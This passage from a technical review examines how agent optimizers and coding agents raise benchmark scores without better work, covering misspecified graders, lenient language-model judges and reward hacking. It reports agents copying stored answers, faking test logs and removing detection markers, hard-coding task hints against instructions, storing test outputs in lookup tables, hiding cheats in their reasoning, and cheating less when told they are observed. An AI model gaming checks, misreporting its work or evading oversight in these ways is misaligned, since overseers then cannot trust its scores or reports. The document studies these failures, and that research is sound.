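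- *Adversarial*: another party exploits the choice of measure for its own ends, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Extremal and causal failures are both misspecification as defined here, and adversarial failures are close to grader gaming. Regressional failures are harder to classify because the noise may or may not change between runs. Noise that changes on every run averages out of g and causes only selection error. But some "noise" is a permanent part of a candidate's score, for example when a language-model judge always gives its writing style higher scores. Repeating the runs won't remove that advantage, and it can reverse the order of two candidates.

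Gaming is a behaviour, whereas misspecification is a property of a grader and a set of candidates, and it exists before any optimizer runs. A misspecified grader can mislead an optimizer that is making honest repairs. Gaming needs a weakness to exploit, but not every such weakness meets the strict definition of misspecification, which requires a reversal. For example, if a judge rewards a particular phrase, adding the phrase raises the score without changing the quality, which is not a reversal. A reversal is usually possible too, because a candidate that uses the phrase and does slightly worse work can now outrank the original.

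### Two hard cases: ALFWorld and LiveMath

Applying the definition requires specifying q, which is surprisingly difficult on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. When Tsui and colleagues ran unguided optimizers on it, in almost every run the optimizer replaced the language model with a fixed program that chooses each action by rule. These programs completed nearly all of the 134 test games, none of which the optimizer had seen, and cost almost nothing to run.

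The optimizer was instructed to raise the benchmark score with as little extra running cost as possible, and the controllers it produced do both. They also complete the games, so for someone who only needs ALFWorld games finished, g and q agree and the controller is an excellent result. But Tsui and colleagues were studying how to make agents better at their work, and they conclude that such solutions do not make the agent better "in any general sense". Suppose q means success on household requests outside this text world. Nobody ran that comparison, but the starting agent could at least attempt those requests. A controller written for ALFWorld's commands probably couldn't, because it has no language model to handle requests its author hadn't foreseen.

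LiveMath, a set of theorem-level mathematics questions with five answer choices, is a clearer case. Most runs answered some of the test questions from the structure of the choices alone and called the model only for the rest. They scored well above the few runs that sent every question to the model. Exploiting how someone wrote the choices is not doing mathematics, and it would not help on a problem without choices. The grader therefore ranked these candidates in the wrong order for almost any purpose a mathematics benchmark might serve.

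The optimizers never saw the 125 test questions, but those questions evidently had the same pattern, so the held-out score rose. Held-out tasks can't expose a shortcut that works on every task from the same source. On LiveMath, GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's coding harness averaged 0.73 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.55. Some of that gap may come from how heavily each optimizer relied on the answer choices.

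### Three failures in production

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which predates the paper quoted above, is a field report on several months of running prompt optimizers in production. It covers ten suites of test cases, nine in legal and commercial document review and one in code quality. The suites contain 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. Wahi is the only author, all the models come from one family, outsiders cannot inspect the systems, and most results come from single runs. The report is therefore good evidence that the failures it describes occur, but it provides little evidence of how often. Three of these failures show misspecification at different points in the grading.

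The most striking case occurred in a loop that was optimizing a judge. The judge was a language model that rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The loop scored each version by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's ratings and the experts'. In one edit, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned loose prose without the expected rating fields. When the evaluation harness could not parse this output, its error-handling code silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the prompt with no rubric as the winner.

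A judge that always gives the same score can beat an informative one on this measure. In an invented example, experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4, 5 and 5. The judge never ranks a worse codebase above a better one, but its mean error is 1.25, while answering 3 every time gives 0.5. A grader that also checked whether the judge could tell good code from bad would have rejected the gutted prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the incident, but also lists it among the rejections by automatic checks, so it is unclear how the team found it.

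The same kind of code can also keep a good candidate from being recognized. In another case, an edit changed the agent's output from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The findings were correct, but the scoring script expected an object and crashed. The crash either stopped the run or gave the candidate a score of zero.

The second failure came from the labels used as correct answers. A program generated them from reviewers' comments on contracts by looking for a particular string in the metadata. If the string was missing, the program marked the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labeled compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to fix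 the supposed error. This improved agreement with the labels, but the agent lost the ability to catch a real violation.

The optimizer read a failed case, found the instruction responsible and removed it. A careful engineer might have done the same with that information, and nothing in the sequence looks like cheating. In a suite of 17 cases, one such label accounts for about six percentage points of the score, as much as many of the gains reported for optimizers.

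The third failure was a threshold. In the compliance suites, the agent had to quote the offending passage, and the grader compared its quotation A with the reviewer's passage B by their *Jaccard overlap*:

> J(A, B) = (tokens in both A and B) / (tokens in either A or B)

A quotation passed if J was at least 0.50. But agents, like human reviewers, often quote the sentence that matters without the standard wording around it. If the reviewer marked 60 distinct tokens and the agent quotes 25 of them, J is 25/60, or 0.42, and a correct answer fails. If another agent copies all 60 and 50 irrelevant ones, J is 60/110, or 0.55, and its quotation passes. Wahi does not report that an optimizer exploited this, but the rule favours any edit that makes the agent quote more.

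### Language-model judges

Many tasks have no answer that code can check, so a second language model judges the work. Wahi found that the judge for code quality was consistently too lenient. One backend service allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its clean naming, while the human expert gave it 1. A user-interface component with a similar leak got 4 from the judge and 2 from the expert. In a third codebase, the code silently discarded every error, and the judge called this "defensive". The judge had identified the relevant code but misjudged it, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

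Judges can also be too harsh. One contract contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. The agent reported the term, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon.

Wahi tried to repair the code-quality judge over six rounds, measuring its agreement with reference ratings of 54 codebases:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
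|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, aimed at leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for backend memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for user-interface leaks | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric did not help. In round 6, Wahi changed only the order of the output, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. A language model generates text in sequence, so if the score comes first, the reasons can only justify a number that is already fixed.

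The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 54 codebases, the rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is a change from 23 exact matches to 28, and the original rubric already had 25. The reference ratings are also a problem, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the codebases. The other 39 ratings came from a language model tuned until it was within 0.3 points of those engineers on average, so most of the table measures how closely one model agrees with another. The final prompt reached 80% agreement on a subset of 15 codebases used for tuning, apparently the same 15 that the engineers rated, which implies only about 41% on the other 39. Overfitting to the 15 or the change in who supplied the ratings could explain the difference.

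A judge that agrees well with reference ratings can still choose poorly between candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with true quality recovered only 21% of the improvement available from picking the best response to each prompt. An overall correlation rises when the judge recognizes that responses to one prompt are generally better than responses to another, but an optimizer uses the judge to compare attempts at the same task.

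Kim (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*. A model converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times using a judge's comments, and Kim scored every version with a fixed formula that the loop never used. On 476 financial tables, average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772. It fell by the same amount in a control loop without the judge's comments, so the comments did not cause the decline. The best of the eight versions averaged 0.019 above the first, but the version the judge scored highest averaged 0.006 to 0.018 below the first, depending on how Kim broke ties. Across Kim's two datasets, 37.5% to 49.1% of the pairs compared were ties. The main problem was that this judge's scores carried little information, not that they consistently rewarded the wrong thing.

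### Why optimization climbs grader error

Wahi argues that grader errors accumulate over a long optimization run rather than cancelling out, for three reasons. First, selection by score rewards candidates with grader errors in their favour as well as those that do better work. Second, the next edit starts from the selected candidate, so the error stays in and others can build on it. Third, when an error is easier to exploit than the real task is to improve, a search is likely to find the error first.

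The tax-rule case suggests another reason, specific to optimizers that read individual results. Wahi's optimizer found the mislabelled case in its list of failures and targeted the rule that caused that failure. A blind search would have deleted that rule only by luck.

How much damage this does depends on the kind of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, where the score is the true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. Among candidates with a given score,

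> expected real lead = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where the lead is the distance above the average candidate and Var is the variance. If quality has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, four fifths of a lead in the score is real. The optimizer wastes some effort on error, but a higher score always means higher expected quality. Independent errors of this kind can exaggerate progress but can't reverse it.

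For quality to fall, errors have to be concentrated where the optimizer is heading. In the follow-up paper, Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Now draw n outputs at random and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. The averages follow directly from the probabilities:

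| n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selecting by the flawed score more than doubles true quality up to n = 8. After that, the search finds D and E more and more often. At n = 100 the score is still rising, but the result is worse than a single random draw. Checking the grader on a few dozen ordinary outputs would probably have revealed no serious error.

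If the large error occurs on a common output instead, quality can fall from the start. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether extreme optimization becomes merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the gap is occasionally very large. In agent optimization, the closest equivalent is an error that gives full marks on every task, as when agents in Wahi's loops read the stored answers.

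### What experiments show

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of this rise and fall. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized against the small ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

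> R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original distribution, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before quality fell. These were GPT-3-era models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall for best-of-n with more recent ones.

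Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect by comparing a language-model judge's verdicts with the correct answers. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of accepted answers rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded matches with the true answer instead and kept everything else the same. The judge's scores did not inflate, and accuracy rose by 0.03. This makes it fairly clear that the judge's reward caused the inflation.

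The possible damage has a ceiling. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy equals

> (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of correct answers rejected),

so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou had lowered accuracy on purpose by making the model answer without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, its accuracy before training was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The same logic applies to agent optimizers. A crude starting agent leaves the most room for real gains, and also the most room for false ones.

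Zhou's results also support Wahi's finding about the order of a judge's output. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review.

### When a flawed grader is good enough

One objection to the climbing argument is that many optimizers produce real improvements even though every grader is flawed. Where the grader rewards what the goal requires, a higher score reflects better work, and an optimizer may use its whole budget on such improvements. For example, anyone who needs an edited spreadsheet would want the script repairs in Tsui and colleagues' SpreadsheetBench runs.

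Experiments with random errors support part of this reply. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes models trained with a grader that was made to err at chosen rates. When the grader rejected 5% of good answers and accepted 5% of bad ones, the best unit-test score during training was 0.892. When both rates were 30%, it was 0.869. At 50%, the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and the best score was 0.781. If 0.781 is what training achieves without a useful signal, training with 30% error rates still produced about four fifths of the gain seen with 5% error rates. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and the errors were random, so the result does not apply to a judge with a consistent bias.

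*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, distinguishes three kinds of grader error by their effect on training. Random errors mostly delay learning. Consistent errors that the model cannot trigger through its own behaviour do limited or gradual damage. Progress stalls or collapses when the grader accepts a kind of bad work that the model can learn to produce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors help training, depending on the starting policy and the learning algorithm.

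These studies train a model's weights, while an agent optimizer edits code and prompts, so the error rates don't carry over directly. But the distinction between errors that candidates can and cannot trigger should matter even more for an optimizer that can rewrite the whole agent. In the five-output example, the trouble began after about eight draws. VeRO's optimizers typically had eight evaluations, but they read the failures before each edit and built on earlier results, so the number of candidates tried understates how hard such an optimizer searches.

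Wahi's own loops also produced an apparently real gain. On the largest suite, of 100 contract-editing cases, one optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for editing and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held-out cases. The similar gains suggest that the optimizer did more than memorize the training cases, but the same language-model judge scored both sets, so any bias in that judge would have raised both figures.

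## Grader gaming: when a higher score comes without better work

*Grader gaming* means raising the score without doing the task better, by exploiting the grader or anything else the score depends on, such as files in the agent's workspace, stored answers or the logs that the evaluation harness reads. In the identity for measured gain, gaming adds to grader error, while the true success rate q stays the same or falls.

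An optimizer can game the grader by editing the target agent in a way that raises the score without helping with the task. The target agent can also game the grader at run time without any edit, for example by finding the answer in a file left over from an earlier evaluation. If the starting agent already reads the answers, its score is too high and the measured gain looks small, but if only the final candidate reads them, the optimizer gets credit for an improvement it didn't make.

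### What agents and optimizers exploit

The simplest form of gaming is copying the answers. In Wahi's early runs, the target agents had file tools and worked in directories that still held the results of earlier evaluations, including the expected answer for each case. The agents found these files and copied from them. On a suite of 47 contract cases, an agent passed all 47 this way, but only 32 (68.1%) in a clean environment. Across six suites, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

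The clean environment also removed the agent's tools, so the missing answers may not explain the whole 31.9-point difference. But the agents could not have earned the perfect score through analysis alone, because they passed all 47 cases, including one with a faulty reference answer that no real analysis would produce. An optimizer also can't use such scores to choose between candidates, because every candidate gets full marks.

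Gaming can also target the grader itself. A well-known early case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a coding agent modifies its own program. Some agents wrote logs of unit tests they had never run, and later treated those logs as proof that their code worked. The developers asked the system to reduce these fabrications, and scored candidates with a function that looked for certain markers in the logs. One candidate removed the markers, although the instructions said to leave them alone. The fabrications continued, but the candidate got a perfect score because the function could no longer detect them.

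An optimizer that knows the scored tasks can also write help for them into the agent. *What 1,000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, posted in May 2026 by a developer using the name megadragon91, describes about six weeks of having a coding agent improve an agent harness on Terminal-Bench 2. The optimizer had instructions to avoid prompt logic tied to particular tasks and not to change the model's reasoning budget. After two and a half hours, it had broken both instructions by raising the reasoning effort from low to medium and writing two functions that recognized phrases from known tasks. One function put ready-made date ranges into the prompt for a task about log files. The other gave the agent directions for a typesetting task, including which file to edit and where to find the permitted synonyms.

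The early experiments used only four or five tasks each, so a hint that turns one failure into a pass raises the score by at least 20 points. Unlike the LiveMath shortcut, this kind of edit would be detectable with a hidden test set, because the hints never apply to new tasks.

Finally, an optimizer can tailor an agent's output to what a language-model judge rewards. In Wahi's compliance suites, a judge compared the agent's reason for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's reason, and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding violations. These figures come from small samples, since each compliance suite has at most 19 cases. No single total that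 small can produce both percentages, so the judge must have scored different numbers of explanations in the two runs.

### Does gaming need intent or a broken rule?

Whether an optimizer broke a rule is a poor test for gaming. In the Terminal-Bench case, raising the reasoning effort violated the instructions, but an agent that thinks longer may well do better work. The developer had good reason to forbid the change, since it makes it hard to tell whether the new agent harness helped, but the change doesn't fool the grader. Wahi's optimizer broke no rule when it filled the explanations with terms that the judge scored highly, but it raised the score without improving the work.

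Intent is harder to assess. One of Wahi's agents wrote, after finding the stored answer, "We will output this exact string", which is unusually explicit evidence of intent. But a model's written reasoning often omits or misrepresents its intent. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models on programming problems with tests that could be bypassed, and all four learned to bypass them. In two of the models, the written reasoning hid or excused nearly every instance, and in the other two it did so for about 30%.

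Gaming can also happen without intent. An optimizer may try ten edits for ordinary reasons, and if a judge's bias happens to raise the score of one of them, the selection rule will keep that edit. Whether the optimizer planned this doesn't matter to someone who wants to know if the agent improved. Intent matters more for predicting behaviour elsewhere, since a system that deliberately looks for weaknesses in one grader will probably look for them in the next.

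One workable test is whether the edit would make sense to someone who wanted the task done well and took the feedback at face value. Applying it doesn't require knowing what the model intended. Deleting the tax rules in Wahi's mislabelled case passes, as do the fixed controllers on ALFWorld, since they complete the games as asked. Removing the markers from the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs fails. Three kinds of edit are harder to classify.

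A hint that helps with one known task may still be a good general rule. Wahi separates rules tied to the *domain* from rules tied to particular *test cases*. A limit on contract length that comes from a published standard would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. But an optimizer might add the same limit because three failed cases exceeded it, and then only those three cases support it. The two rules can have identical wording, so a reviewer needs the edit history to tell them apart. The date ranges in the Terminal-Bench case are easier to judge because they are useless outside one task. The command that listed the machine's tools in the Meta-Harness run is useful on almost any task.

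Using the wording that the judge rewards may be part of the job. A legal department might want every report to use the official names of violations. Wahi also describes a case in which the agent flagged the right clause for a valid reason, but the judge failed it because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. Adding the phrase would correct that unfair failure. If the judge had been rejecting sound explanations before, some of the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% may have made the score more accurate. The rise would still not show an improvement in the agent's work, which did not change, but it would be partly due to a starting score that was too low.

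The third is an answer the model memorized from public data. Its training data may have included a benchmark's questions and solutions, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks. However, nothing exploits the grader during the run, and because the model stays the same throughout the loop, memorized answers raise both the starting and final scores and largely cancel out of the measured gain. They would inflate the gain if an edit made them easier to recall. A prompt that names the benchmark and asks for its known solutions could do this, and would clearly be gaming.

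### Visible and hidden tests of the same program

These cases are good evidence that gaming occurs, but not of how much of a score it can account for. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure this on long programming tasks. Each of their 30 tasks asks for a complete program, ranging from a parser for JSON data, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, that check one feature at a time. A hidden set, with 93 tests on average, checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires every combination, and each task has a reference program that passes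 both sets. For a program c, they define the *reward hacking gap* as

> Δ(c) = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

Each run resembles a run of an agent optimizer because an outer search loop calls a coding agent, runs the visible tests and chooses which version to develop further. But the loop edits ordinary software rather than another agent, so the results apply to agent optimizers only by analogy.

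Visible scores were close to the maximum for almost every combination of agent and search strategy, while hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three search strategies. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The abstract gives this figure as 28 and doesn't mention that it describes the upper end of the distribution, not the average. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

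Four of the programs that Zhao and colleagues examined had gaps for quite different reasons:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, earlier version in one search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C "compiler" with stored outputs, same search | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

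The first two rows come from a run in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked on a C compiler. The earlier version was a real but mediocre compiler of 7,900 lines. In a later version, Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and had the program look them up. This program cannot compile anything, but the search strategy chose it over the real compiler because it passed more visible tests.

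The database agent wrote sensible code for each feature but no shared structure to connect them, so queries that combine features fail. Claude's C Compiler, a separate project of 186,000 lines, had passed a large public test suite before Zhao and colleagues tried it on SpecBench. It handles nearly all valid programs but also accepts many invalid ones, because the suite used in its development contained only valid programs. Neither failure is gaming in the sense used here. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most gaps came from features that did not work together.

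They nevertheless treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. This is too broad, because an honest programmer who cannot make the features work together will also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect a lack of skill as easily as gaming.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents would close the gap if they could see tests of combined features. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although the hidden set for that task has only 11 tests, so each is worth nine points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely moved, and the team concludes that those combinations are hard to program. The gap is therefore a useful measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but gaming is only one of several causes.

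### Longer searches and self-review

The current version of *SpecBench* reprints an earlier paper by the same team as an appendix, which contains the experiments most relevant to optimizers. Zhao and colleagues gave a tree-search optimizer 100 steps to improve a piece of code, using a public score to guide the search and a private score to check the result. They ran it with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, three times on each task.

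On KernelBench, the optimizer had to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. On ALE-Bench, the optimizer improved algorithms for ten scheduling, packing and similar problems. The public score covered a few instances of each problem, and the private score the full set.

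Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. The gap between the public and private success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 search steps to 57.8 points after 100.

They suggest that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and that later ones increasingly exploit the public score. Some edits were certainly exploits, such as switching off the calculations a network needs to learn. But the count also includes legitimate work. A kernel may run much faster but take up too little of the training time to speed up training measurably. Longer searches also make it more likely that timing noise will lift some version's public speed just above the starting point. The widening gap is good evidence that the public score becomes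 less trustworthy as the search goes on, but it does not establish that three quarters of the runs involved cheating.

The team then tried *retrospection*, in which the model reviewed the history of its own edits and checked whether it had been exploiting the benchmark. If the review found a problem, later prompts included a warning about it. The review ran at random after a fixed share of steps or whenever the public score reached a new best.

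| When the model reviewed its edits | KernelBench runs counted as hacks | ALE-Bench runs counted as hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score cut the KernelBench rate by 19 points but raised the ALE-Bench rate by 21. There is no obvious reason why reviews after 15% of steps should help when reviews after 10% or 20% do not, so the benefit at 15% may not be reproducible. The ALE-Bench rates also come from only ten problems. Even with reviews, selection was still based on the public score, so a version that exploited it still had the advantage.

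### Impossible tasks and one added sentence

On most tasks, someone has to examine a passing solution to tell whether the agent solved the task or cheated. ImpossibleBench avoids this by altering the tests of ordinary programming problems so that no correct solution can pass, which means any agent that passes has cheated. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three Claude models on such problems as coding agents. They worked on single tasks, and no optimizer was editing the agents.

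Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 21.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, passed 2 of 120. Cheating did not rise or fall steadily with model strength. Half the tasks contained tests that contradicted each other, and no model passed any of those. In the other half, one test expected a wrong answer, and Sonnet passed 43% of these tasks. Each time, the agent passed by writing a special case into its solution that produced the wrong answer for that one test.

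Ghosh then added a sentence to Sonnet's instructions and reran 60 of the tasks with one wrong test. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Sonnet passed, to check whether the added sentence discouraged honest work.

| Sentence added | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 28 |
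| The session is recorded | 6 | 29 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 | 28 |

All four sentences had a large effect. In a later repeat, Sonnet cheated on 24 of the 60 tasks without a notice and on 6 when told of the recording. Ghosh also offered the agent a second command line and told it, falsely, that nobody recorded or reviewed what happened there. It cheated on only 4 tasks and wrote none of those cheats through the second command line. This result and the success of the last of the four sentences, which mentions no observer, both suggest that fear of detection is not the full explanation. Perhaps Sonnet hadn't treated special-casing as forbidden until told it was, but Ghosh's data cannot separate that from an expectation of being caught.

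When asked for a final report, the models admitted all 55 cheats from the first study, including those made under the reviewer notice, with statements such as "only because I hard-coded one test input". But during the task, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text. The report prompt asked for anything the user should know, and a less pointed question might draw fewer admissions.

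Cheating came early in these runs. The median cheat appeared at the model's fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent had not yet run any tests. A streak of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. In the KernelBench result, the problem instead grew over 100 steps, but the tasks differ. An impossible task has no honest route to a pass, and the agent can read the faulty test at the start, whereas a kernel optimizer usually has some honest improvements to find first.

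Ghosh's result also applies to prompt optimization. If a target agent's prompt contains the sentence against special-casing and some of the benchmark's tests are wrong, an optimizer would raise the score by deleting that sentence. On Ghosh's 60 tasks, the difference was 21 passes, all of them false. Ghosh tested only one model on one benchmark of short functions, so the effect could be much smaller on an ordinary benchmark with a few faulty tests.

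### How an accepted cheat spreads

Optimizers that keep an archive of earlier candidates read their own or each other's past work along with its scores. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when coding agents can read a cheat that has already succeeded. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Luna, on ImpossibleBench problems that each had one wrong test. Every agent had instructions not to special-case tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

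When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. The information available to agent optimizers normally shows that the score decides which candidate wins, so they may always be working under the condition that produced more cheating here.

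When the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example produced most of the effect. In a separate experiment, going from no accepted cheats to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the much older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

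Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a second language model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read those submissions still cheated. An accepted label suggested that cheating was permitted. Rejection removed that suggestion, but agents could still learn from the code how to pass a test that every correct solution fails.

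Warnings worked better if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of the agents cheated if the file gave no verdict on the cheat, and 82% did if the file had marked it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could read the work of six neighbours, and none of the submissions had a label. Even so, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. By the fourth round after the planted cheat appeared, 30% of the agents were cheating in networks without warnings and 12% in networks where honest agents posted them.

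The evidence on whether cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, although the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. An optimizer that runs a whole search in one long conversation may therefore be more prone to repeated cheating than one that starts a new conversation for each edit. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

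Hu and colleagues found similar copying with a different method. They gave coding agents reference code written by other models that had learned in training to bypass tests. When given ten examples of one kind of bypass, GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1% of its submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 in 85%, and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 17%. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments is therefore probably specific to that model and setting rather than typical of Claude models.

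Neither group tested an agent optimizer. Vaid's tasks also left agents no honest way to pass, which makes copying far more attractive than on ordinary tasks. Still, Vaid's setup resembles Meta-Harness's directory of earlier candidates. A gamed candidate in that directory would appear with its high score, much like the accepted label in Vaid's file, and the optimizer could copy its code.

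## Variation between identical runs

An agent's score can also rise when the agent, the grader and the machines all stay the same. *Run-to-run variance* is the variation in score between repeated runs of one agent under the same conditions. It is part of the sampling-error term in the identity for measured gain. It excludes the effect of memory and time limits, which moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by up to 6 points in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

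### Why the same agent behaves differently

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

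Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

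The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is computed as 0.1. A model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

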